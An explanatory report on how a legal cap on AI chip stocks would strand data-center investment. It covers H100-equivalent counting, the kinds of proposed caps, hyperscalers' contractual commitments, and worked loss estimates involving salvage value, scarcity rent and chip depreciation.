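# Stranded data-center investment as an obstacle to capping AI chip stocks

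## What is a cap on AI chip stocks, and what could it strand?

A cap on AI chip stocks, or stock cap, is a legal limit on how many AI chips a country or the whole world may hold at one time. Its proponents fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, and they see hardware as the part of AI development that a government can most easily count. Companies have promised trillions of dollars for data centers, power and chips because they expect the stock of chips to keep growing. A cap below the level they have planned for would leave part of that money without a return.

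### Chips and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. The same chips can do both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's chip use in 2025 was for inference and the rest was for research and training. The best-known AI chip is Nvidia's H100. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply.

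Analysts measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

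H100-equivalents are a rough unit because chips differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, and it can be far off for inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. A cap written in H100-equivalents would probably limit training capacity more reliably than inference capacity, since an owner could swap old chips for ones better suited to inference and serve more users without raising its H100-equivalent total.

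The chip stock is all the chips that exist at one time, and the flow is what manufacturers add each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. Retirements aside, two thirds of the computing power in place that December was less than a year old. To meet a cap set at the January 2025 level, owners would have had to switch off two thirds of the computing power they had in December. Growth has been similar since 2022, at about 3.3 times a year according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

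*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, taken from Epoch AI's data, though the figure is probably in H100-equivalents rather than actual chips. Epoch AI's sales data include chips that have been delivered but are not yet running, and do not subtract chips that owners have retired. A law capping the stock would have to specify whether each of these groups counts, and that choice can determine whether a shipment that has not been unpacked is legal.

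### Why limit hardware at all

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, requires very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 range from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI. Computing hardware is physical, so inspectors can measure it and governments can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. Few companies have much of this hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists these traits as reasons to build checks around it. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The other owners include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are younger companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them.

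Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes to a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make those chips, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centers, which are hard to find and can increasingly pool their work across long distances.

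AI capability depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 technical advances behind two prominent open models and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett also cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a fixed cap would permit more capable AI every year. A government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually below the number of chips already running.

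### Three kinds of rule

People use "cap" for several different policies, which would affect data-center investors differently. A stock cap limits how many chips may exist. A construction ban stops new data centers from being built but lets owners put newer chips into existing ones. Such bans are usually temporary, in which case they are called moratoriums. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez takes this approach. A use limit restricts what chips may be used for, for instance by forbidding very large training runs, but does not limit their number.

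The titles of published proposals are a poor guide to the kind of limit they propose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a use limit, a ban on developing AI systems above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes quotas on chip production, modeled in part on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Such a quota limits the flow of new chips, but the stock keeps rising unless the quota is as low as the number of chips that wear out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) discusses a public "compute reserve" that would buy up chips and release them, or lease out time on them, at a chosen pace. This would also slow growth without affecting existing hardware.

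Few published proposals set a number for the total stock of AI chips. None of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared does, and only two provide for production caps. Their numerical limits apply to training runs, with outright bans starting somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, or to processing speed, for which two proposals set thresholds of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so those thresholds correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s working together. They don't limit how many such clusters can exist worldwide. Anyone estimating the cost of a stock cap therefore has to assume a level for the cap.

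### What a leading draft agreement would do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the full text of a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues think AI far beyond human ability could lead to human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward it, possibly for decades. For a treaty with that aim, the draft is lenient on hardware.

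The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and further training of models that predate the agreement may use at most 10²³. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, and governments have 120 days to arrange this. Owners keep their property, large data centers stay where they are, and the chips can keep running existing models. New chips may still be sold. Sales within and between member states have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial.

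Two provisions could nonetheless affect the stock. The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may limit yearly production of AI chips to a level that allows for replacing old ones and for "modest expansion" in approved uses. The draft gives no figure, but a quota that covered only replacements would cap the stock at its current size. Under the other provision, if inspectors cannot establish what a facility's chips are doing, the owner must power them off and is left with working hardware that earns nothing.

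Scher and colleagues considered going further by eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided that this extra security was not clearly worth losing the chips' ordinary benefits, though the companion treaty to the book mentions a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. Scher and colleagues concede that even their milder version "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but accept those costs because they judge the alternative to be far worse.

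### What it means to strand an investment

A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because rules, technology or demand have changed. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Salvage value is what an asset is worth in its best remaining use once a rule forbids the planned one. Confusing these terms can easily inflate the estimated loss. Much of the cost of any data center is sunk by the day it opens, but the data center isn't stranded as long as it earns what its owner expected. If a rule forbids the planned use, the loss is the asset's value in that use minus its salvage value, which may be considerable for a chip that can switch from training to inference.

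How much investment a cap strands depends heavily on how far each project has got. Data-center investment falls into four groups: installed, under construction, contracted but not started, and announced. In the contracted group, a company has signed purchase commitments (promises to pay for equipment, power or buildings not yet delivered) but has not started construction.

Suppose a company plans four identical data-center halls on one site. Each is designed to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents and costs $5 billion, with $3 billion for chips and $2 billion for the building, cooling and power supply. The first hall is running, the second is under construction, the third has signed contracts, and the fourth has only been announced. A law then freezes the national stock at the number of chips operating that day and lets every owner keep the chips it has.

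The running hall loses nothing at first, and it may earn more because customers can no longer turn to new capacity elsewhere. This extra income for owners of permitted chips is called a scarcity rent. When the chips later wear out, the company can replace them only up to the same 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each new chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, the limit allows about 43,000 of them. Unless each new chip draws much more power than the old ones, part of the hall and its grid connection will stand idle.

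The company loses money on the hall under construction. It has finished the $2 billion shell and taken delivery of $1 billion worth of chips, which are still in crates. The law limits the number of chips in operation, so the company is not allowed to switch these on. If it recovers $1.2 billion by selling the chips to owners who need replacements and renting the building out for ordinary computing, and pays $0.4 billion to cancel the remaining orders, it loses $2.2 billion.

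The company has paid $0.2 billion in deposits for the contracted hall. Getting out costs another $0.8 billion in cancellation fees and payments under a take-or-pay electricity contract, which requires the buyer to pay a minimum amount even if it takes no power. The company never spends the other $4 billion. It drops the announced hall from its investor presentation and gives up the profit it hoped for, but loses hardly any money.

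| Hall | Planned cost | Spent so far | Cost of getting out | Recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | $5.0bn | $5.0bn | none | stays in use | none |
| Under construction | $5.0bn | $3.0bn | $0.4bn | $1.2bn | $2.2bn |
| Contracted, not started | $5.0bn | $0.2bn | $0.8bn | none | $1.0bn |
| Merely announced | $5.0bn | close to none | none | none | close to none |
| Total | $20.0bn | $8.2bn | $1.2bn | $1.2bn | $3.2bn |

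The cap would strand $3.2 billion of the spending on this site, or 16% of the $20 billion that a headline would describe as at risk. The loss depends heavily on the level of the cap. If the cap leaves room for the second hall, the loss drops to $1 billion. If the cap is set at half of what is running, 50,000 H100-equivalents in the first hall have to be shut down, and part of the $5 billion spent there is stranded as well.

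The other kinds of rule would affect the same site differently. A moratorium on construction would stop the contracted and announced halls, but the company could keep filling its first hall with increasingly powerful chips. Whether it could finish the half-built hall would depend on grandfathering, the exemption of assets or projects that existed before a rule took effect. Under a use limit like that of Scher and colleagues, all four halls could open if inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. The company's loss would then depend on how much of its expected income was to come from training frontier models, and on whether permitted work could fill the space.

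## How much has been committed to AI data centers, and how binding is it?

By late October 2026, the hyperscalers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to about $3.2 trillion of future spending, most of it for AI data centers. Bloomberg calculated that total from the companies' reports to investors. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases such as equipment, buildings and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

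The companies have not yet paid this money, and a cap would not cost them all of it. In the example of the four halls, the company got out of a $5 billion project for $1 billion. Whether companies could leave real projects as cheaply depends on contract terms that they only partly disclose.

### How the total divides among the companies

Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for about a third of Bloomberg's total and Meta for about a quarter. On September 30, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not begun, according to its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives figures for Meta and Amazon on the same date. Subtracting the amounts for these three companies from Bloomberg's total leaves roughly $0.9 trillion for Microsoft and Oracle, most of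 it leases.

| Company | Purchases | Leases not yet begun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924bn | $131bn | $1,055bn |
| Meta | $455bn | $356bn | $810bn |
| Amazon | $254bn | $165bn | $419bn |
| Microsoft and Oracle (by subtraction) | about $270bn | about $650bn | about $920bn |
| All five | $1.9tn | $1.3tn | $3.2tn |

Microsoft has not updated its purchase figures since its annual report, so they date from the end of June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). If Microsoft's orders grew over the summer as Alphabet's did, the total is somewhat too low.

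Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. Much of the increase came between the end of March and the end of June, when its purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion to $811 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*. Meta's total grew more than eightfold in the year to July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. In March Meta still had only $182.9 billion of leases that had not begun, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), so that part of its total nearly doubled in six months.

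The companies' totals are only roughly comparable because they count commitments differently. When a contract's price or volume can vary, Alphabet records the most it could have to pay, while Meta and Amazon record the least. Alphabet also includes about $122 billion that is mainly open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out its routine open orders because it can generally cancel them. Alphabet's total is therefore closer to the maximum it will pay, and Meta's and Amazon's are closer to the minimum.

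### What the total includes and leaves out

Some of the $3.2 trillion is unrelated to data centers. Alphabet and Amazon include licenses for content such as video, and Meta includes consumer hardware from its Reality Labs division. Alphabet's licenses came to $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the extract from its annual report in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. That is less than 1% of its present purchase commitments. Amazon reports content together with energy and software, but that whole line is $94.8 billion, or 3% of the five-company total. Meta does not disclose how much of its figure is for Reality Labs. Unless that share is very large, removing the unrelated items would lower the total by only a few percent.

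The total excludes debt and leases that are already running. The leases are a minor omission for Alphabet, which had about $24 billion of remaining payments on them at the end of June (Alphabet, 2026). Its long-term debt was much larger, at $101 billion. But an estimate of what a cap could strand should leave debt out, because adding a loan to the data center it financed would count the same investment twice.

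Guarantees are a more serious omission. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centers and power equipment, which is not counted among its purchases or leases. Under some of these guarantees, Alphabet must pay a data center's bills if the tenant fails to. They cost little while demand is strong and tenants fail one at a time, but a cap could make many tenants fail at once.

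Bloomberg's count also covers only five companies and omits neoclouds, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all Chinese firms. If the owners of the other 29% of the world's AI computing power had made commitments in proportion to their share, the world total would be about $4.5 trillion.

That extrapolation is probably too high, because several companies can make commitments for the same data center. Suppose a neocloud leases a building and orders chips so that it can rent computing power to Meta. The $3.2 trillion already includes Meta's commitment to the neocloud, so adding the neocloud's lease and chip order would count the project twice. Bloomberg's total can also include double-counting if one of the five companies rents capacity from another.

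### Why commitments and capital spending overlap

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on buildings and equipment in a given period. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies expected to spend $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. This figure overlaps with the $3.2 trillion, so adding the two would count some spending twice.

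Purchase commitments can overlap with planned capital spending for the same year. A server that Alphabet orders in August and receives in November is a purchase commitment on September 30, but by the end of the year it is part of 2026 capital spending and Alphabet no longer lists it as a commitment. Alphabet spent $132.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It needed another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Much of that fourth-quarter spending was probably already under contract in September.

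Other commitments, such as those for electricity and rented cloud capacity, are running costs and never become capital spending. Leases can count as either. Meta (2026) includes in its capital spending the principal payments on finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit. In July Meta expected its capital spending, defined this way, to be $130–145 billion in 2026. It raised its plan substantially in October, according to InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026).

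One can avoid double counting by adding what a company has already built to what it still owes under contracts on the same day. At the end of June, Alphabet had $321 billion of property and equipment after depreciation and had promised a further $902 billion in purchases and leases, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

### When a contract binds the buyer

On paper, about $2.8 trillion of the $3.2 trillion is firm. This includes leases, plus purchases that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon treat as fixed, guaranteed or non-cancelable. The rest is mainly Alphabet's open orders and purchases by Microsoft and Oracle, whose terms are less clear.

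Even a non-cancelable contract obliges the buyer to pay only if the seller delivers, and a cap on AI chip stocks would prevent some sellers from delivering but not others. A utility could still supply electricity, and a landlord could still hand over the building, even if the chips inside had to stay off. But a cloud provider that was not allowed to switch on new chips could not supply the computing power it had sold, so its customer would probably owe it nothing.

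American contract law generally excuses a party when a new government rule makes its obligations impracticable to perform. That would seldom help a data-center company, since paying rent or an electricity bill would remain legal under a cap. The company could argue instead that the cap had destroyed the purpose of the contract. Courts rarely accept this argument from a buyer whose deal has merely become unprofitable, and a building that can still house ordinary computers has not lost all its purpose.

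The parties can also agree in advance on what happens if the law changes. Neither Alphabet nor Meta mentions such clauses in the notes on commitments in its June or March filing. Investors and legislators cannot tell from those notes which contracts would survive a cap. Before setting one, legislators could reasonably require companies to disclose the clauses.

### Chip orders and cloud contracts

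Chips and other hardware make up the largest part of Alphabet's commitments. In June, Alphabet owed $707.0 billion under contracts with more than a year to run. It attributed the "significant majority" to long-term supply agreements that reserve future production capacity for its servers and other technical equipment. According to Sean, the agreements now run through 2032, with most payments due by the end of 2031.

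Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported an agreement of similar length, under which Meta will buy 6 gigawatts' worth of equipment from the chipmaker AMD over five years, starting in the second half of 2026. AMD's chief executive put the price in the "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, which implies at least $60 billion in all. Meta has also had to set aside $5 billion under another multi-year purchase agreement, with a supplier it does not name, and cannot use that money for anything else until it has met its obligations.

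Whether a cap releases chip buyers from their purchase commitments depends on what it forbids. If it forbids the sale of new chips, the supplier cannot lawfully deliver them, and the buyer probably does not have to pay. If it forbids only operating them, the supplier can still deliver the chips and charge for them, so a rule that may look gentler than a sales ban could leave buyers paying for hardware they cannot use.

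A buyer can also break the contract and pay compensation. The supplier normally has to subtract from its claim what it saves by not making the chips, or what it could earn by selling them to someone else. Under a national cap, the supplier could look for customers abroad. A worldwide cap would leave it few customers beyond owners replacing old chips, so it could claim more from the buyer.

Chipmakers have made commitments to their own suppliers. In its filing for the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported about $50 billion of commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity. That amount has probably grown considerably since then, because its customers' orders have risen fast. Adding it to the hyperscalers' orders would count much of the same spending twice, because much of it pays for making the chips they ordered. If a hyperscaler cancels an order, Nvidia may still have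 to pay for manufacturing the chips and for their memory. Google designs its own AI chips, so some of Alphabet's supply agreements probably already cover chip production.

Meta relies heavily on computing power that other companies own, and cloud contracts are among the largest items in its $454.5 billion of purchases. Under one unusual arrangement, which Meta keeps separate from its non-cancelable contracts, it may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but it owes less if the provider finds other customers. If the provider's chips were already running when a cap took effect, scarcity would make other customers easy to find, and Meta might owe very little.

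### Leases that have not begun

A company often signs a data-center lease years before it can move in, and it starts paying when the landlord hands over the space. The leases Alphabet has signed but not yet started begin between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Meta's begin as late as 2036 and can last 30 years. The long leases are probably not typical, since Alphabet's leases already under way in June had an average of about eight and a half years left.

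Alphabet describes its lease terms as non-cancelable. A cap would not normally prevent a landlord from finishing a building, so the tenant would have to pay rent on halls it could not fill with AI chips. If the cap came with a construction ban, the landlord might be unable to finish and the tenant might be free to leave. Even ordinary delays can free the tenant, depending on the contract. BTW Media points out that Meta does not disclose its overall protection against late delivery.

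The lease totals also overstate what the commitments are worth today, because they count a dollar due in 2050 the same as a dollar due next year. A lease at $1 billion a year for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total. At 3.8%, the average rate Alphabet uses to value its operating leases, those payments are worth about $18 billion now. Of the three companies in the table, discounting affects Meta's total the most, because leases make up 44% of its commitments.

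### Construction contracts

Construction contracts are probably the easiest commitments to leave. They are short, because a data center usually takes one to three years to build. The American Institute of Architects' standard form lets an owner stop work for its own convenience at any time. The owner then pays for the work done, the contractor's costs of stopping, and any agreed termination fee. Hyperscalers negotiate their own terms, but few would give up a right that ordinary building owners have.

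The amount committed to AI data centers is hard to establish. Amazon reports $159.6 billion of agreements to acquire property and equipment, but doesn't separate construction from servers. Nearly half is due by the end of 2027. A company that stopped building partway would avoid paying the contractor the rest of the price, but would be left with an unfinished building and possibly a power contract for it.

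### Electricity

Electricity contracts come in two main forms. In a power purchase agreement, a company buys the output of a power plant, often before the plant exists. In a utility service agreement, the company pays the local utility to connect a site to the grid and supply power.

Alphabet's energy agreements last from three to 26 years, with obligations running to 2054. Most are take-or-pay contracts with what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". Under a cap on AI chips, Alphabet would still have to pay either the contract minimum or the termination fee, because the power plants supplying it could keep operating.

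If one power plant project does not meet certain conditions, Alphabet must make a single payment of about $3.5 billion and take over the generating equipment, according to a passage from its annual report reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). Alphabet could then at least sell or run the equipment.

Meta's $454.5 billion total excludes its clean-energy contracts, which run for nine to 25 years and set no fixed or minimum volume. Meta gives no separate total for them. They may be costly to leave even without a minimum, because many contracts of this type oblige the buyer to take whatever a wind or solar farm produces.

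Utilities have begun to demand similar guarantees, because they build power lines and substations for data centers that might never open. Ohio's regulator approved such terms for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it requested, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which demand builds up, and a company that cancels its project owes an exit fee. These terms protect other electricity customers from the cost of a failed project, but they make a cap more expensive for the data center's owner.

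### How much of the money belongs to projects already under way

Company accounts allow a rough division of Alphabet's investment by stage at the end of June 2026.

| Stage | Alphabet's investment |
|---|---|
| Installed | $198bn after depreciation, including offices |
| Under construction | $123bn spent so far |
| Under contract | $902bn still to pay |
| Merely announced | no figure |

Alphabet classes the $123 billion as "assets not yet in service", mostly servers, buildings and related equipment awaiting completion. The total had risen to $145 billion by the end of September. These assets, like the half-built hall in the example, are the most exposed to a sudden freeze.

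The $902 billion is harder to interpret because some of it will pay for chips and electricity for halls that are already under construction or running, and some is for halls that nobody has started. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon sort their commitments by type of contract and due date, but not by site. Leases add to the difficulty because a tenant's lease may not have begun even though the landlord has nearly finished the building.

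Due dates give a rough indication of how binding the commitments are. Alphabet must pay $213.4 billion of its purchase commitments within twelve months of September 30. By the end of 2027, Meta must pay $167.3 billion of its purchase commitments, and Amazon must pay $77.9 billion under its property and equipment agreements. Together, these payments are about 30% of the three companies' commitments, excluding leases and Amazon's commitments for energy, content and software. Most of these payments are probably for equipment already in production or sites where work has started.

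The other 70% falls due later, and much of it must be for computing capacity that does not exist yet. But not all of it belongs in the contracted-but-not-started group, because a 20-year electricity contract for a hall that opened last month also has most of its payments far in the future.

The $3.2 trillion should not include projects that companies have only announced, because nobody has signed a contract for them. A company's investment plans can therefore be much larger than its commitments.

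## How much value would a given cap destroy?

A cap costs owners the money they cannot get back from the assets it idles, minus whatever they gain because chips have become scarce. As a formula:

Private loss = unrecovered cost + payments that cannot be canceled − salvage value − scarcity rent

The first three parts concern assets the owner can no longer use as planned, such as chips in crates or an empty hall. Scarcity rent comes from the chips that stay in use.

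### What each part measures

Unrecovered cost is what an owner paid for an asset minus what the asset has already earned back. Companies approximate it in their accounts with book value, which is the asset's price minus the depreciation so far. Depreciation spreads that price over the asset's expected life.

A chip's book value can differ greatly from the cost its owner has yet to recover. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. At the rents of the time and 70% utilization, it earned $32,500 above running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. The owner recovered the $40,000 in about a year and a half. Under a six-year depreciation schedule, the chip's book value after two years would still be $26,700. If a cap idled the chip at that point, the owner would report a $26,700 loss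 on an investment that had already made a profit. The owner would also give up the roughly $50,700 that Zeoli's figures imply the chip would earn in years three to six.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) calls the present value of such future income "value in use". This is the best measure of what an owner stands to lose, but it depends on management forecasts that outsiders cannot see. The formula starts from cost because cost is easier to check. The two measures agree when an investment earns just enough to repay its cost and provide the return that investors require. Cost understates the loss for the H100 bought in 2023 and overstates it for a chip bought at the top of a shortage, just before rents fall.

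Payments that cannot be canceled count toward the loss only if they buy something the owner cannot use, such as rent on an empty hall, rather than electricity for running chips. Payments due far in the future should also be discounted. In January 2026 Alphabet signed a power purchase agreement worth $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If it pays in equal yearly amounts, the present value at the start of 2027 is about $6.7 billion at a 3.8% discount rate. Alphabet could probably resell electricity it did not need, so its loss would be the gap between the contract price and the market price.

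There is little evidence on the salvage value of AI chips. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found new A100s, the generation before the H100, listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800. A commenter on Reddit put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that such asking prices do not establish a resale value for the whole market. A cap would also change resale prices, especially a worldwide cap that left few buyers for surplus chips.

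Buildings are harder to sell than chips. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* notes that abandoned data centers often stood vacant for long periods even before the AI boom, and that today's are larger and more specialized. Their grid connections may keep more of their value, as they did at old coal plants, where solar and wind farms now use them. Unfinished sites can find buyers in a boom. The SEC's *Property and Equipment* data for Meta show $1.48 billion of construction in progress and land held for sale in March 2026. After a cap, many companies would try to sell such sites at once, and no buyer could fill them with additional AI chips.

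Scarcity rent is the hardest part to estimate, and the closest evidence comes from a shortage rather than a legal cap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 participants in the chip rental market, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If a chip is in use 70% of the time, the extra 65 cents comes to about $4,000 a year. In the example of the four halls, the running hall would earn an extra $400 million a year if it held 100,000 H100s, which would cover the company's $3.2 billion loss in eight years.

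A cap could push rents higher than an ordinary shortage does, because high rents normally bring new supply and a cap would prevent that. But renters can pay more only if their own customers do. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the prices users pay for AI plunged and growth in spending on AI slowed sharply. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes startups that may have rented too much. If demand is already weakening when a cap arrives, scarcity rent could be small. Some investments would then have lost money even without a cap, and those losses should not be attributed to it.

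An existing contract may also keep a chip's owner from collecting the increase. Large AI developers often rent chips for four or five years at a fixed price, according to SemiAnalysis. Until such a contract ends, the developer, not the owner, benefits from the scarcity. An owner with many running chips, short contracts and few chips on order could gain from the cap overall, making its private loss negative.

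### Chips wear out before buildings and power contracts

A cap destroys little value in an asset that is nearly worn out, so the total loss depends heavily on how long each asset lasts. In Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, servers and network equipment generally have a life of six years, and buildings have a life of seven to 40 years. The power purchase agreement that Alphabet signed in January runs for about 20 years, long enough for three generations of servers.

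Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of the purchase cost of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025. The rest was mainly data-center land and buildings. Suppose a company spends $100 in these proportions and its buildings last 25 years. Ignoring land, which does not depreciate, the unrecovered cost falls as follows:

| Years after opening | Servers | Buildings | Total |
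|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 3 | $30 | $35 | $65 |
| 6 | none | $30 | $30 |

If a cap prevented the company from replacing its servers after six years, the whole accounting loss would be on the building, and the power contract would add a further loss. A cap therefore strands mostly chips if it takes effect quickly, and mostly buildings and power contracts if it takes effect slowly.

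Companies replace chips quickly, which would help them adapt to a cap. In the first quarter of 2026, servers and network assets made up 77% of Meta's depreciation. Most of the value Meta loses to age each year is in equipment it has to keep replacing, and under a cap it could stop buying replacements.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

How long an AI chip lasts is disputed, partly because large profits depend on the answer. *What Is GPU Depreciation?* (Sean, 2026) collects the server lifespans that companies assumed in their latest annual reports.

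| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Disclosed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Some cut from six to five in 2025 | 2025 profit $1.0bn lower |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in 2025 | 2025 profit $2.6bn higher |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated | None |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated | None |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 | 2023 expenses $20m lower |

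On January 1, 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of its servers' useful life, and Meta raised its own. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of AI development. Meta had assumed four to five years as recently as 2023, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

The best-known critic is the investor Michael Burry, who thinks the hardware's real economic life is two to three years. According to the National Law Review, he estimated that large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supports four to six years. Fortune (2026) reported a related criticism by Brightman, who considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital.

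H100 rents seemed to support the critics at the end of 2025, but they later recovered. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) noted that the hourly rent had fallen by 70%, from over $8 to around $2.50, and argued that strong demand for older chips would have kept it higher. By September 2026, an index of short-term H100 rents stood at $2.75, and some owners had renewed contracts at the prices they charged two or three years earlier.

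The chips rarely fail. Zeoli cites a US research cluster that replaced fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year. Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, about nine years after it began offering them. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February that it had never retired an A100 server.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is unconvinced that the companies' depreciation schedules are unreasonable. Companies use similar chips for different purposes and replace them on different plans, so their estimates of useful life can differ in good faith. Overestimates also hurt the companies later, as when Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early. Rajgopal is less reassured, and argues that an old chip can still work even if the investment in it never paid off.

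The two sides are partly measuring different things. Brightman's test includes the purchase cost, which is a fair way to judge an investment. But once the chip is installed, that cost is sunk, and the owner will keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. A six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so it is still worth keeping, even though it may have been a poor purchase for someone who bought it late.

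How long owners keep chips running matters most for a cap, because each retired chip makes room for a new one. The evidence points to six years or more. Burry's shorter period is more useful for estimating how quickly a chip loses value if its owner has to leave it in storage.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 100 units of AI chips in use and companies have 60 more on order, where a unit could be 10,000 H100-equivalents. Chips last five years, slightly less than most companies assume, and the installed chips are evenly spread in age, so 20 units wear out at the end of each year. The 60 units on order arrive just as a cap takes effect.

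With a cap of 100, companies cannot switch on any of the 60 units of new chips at first. They install 20 units at the end of each of the first three years, as the oldest chips retire. The waiting chips keep some of their value because they save companies from buying replacements later.

Delayed chips lose value because better ones are available for less money by the time companies can use them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the cost of the same computing power falls by 33% a year. Rents on old chips have fallen more slowly. Zeoli calculates that the A100's rent fell by about 18% a year over six years. The table shows the loss at both rates, in units of today's price for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

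| Cap | Running units shut down | Orders installed at once | Orders that wait | Loss at 18% a year | Loss at 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | none | 20 each for 2, 3 and 4 years | 30 | 45 |
| 100 | none | none | 20 each for 1, 2 and 3 years | 19 | 32 |
| 130 | none | 30 | 20 for 1 year, 10 for 2 years | 7 | 12 |

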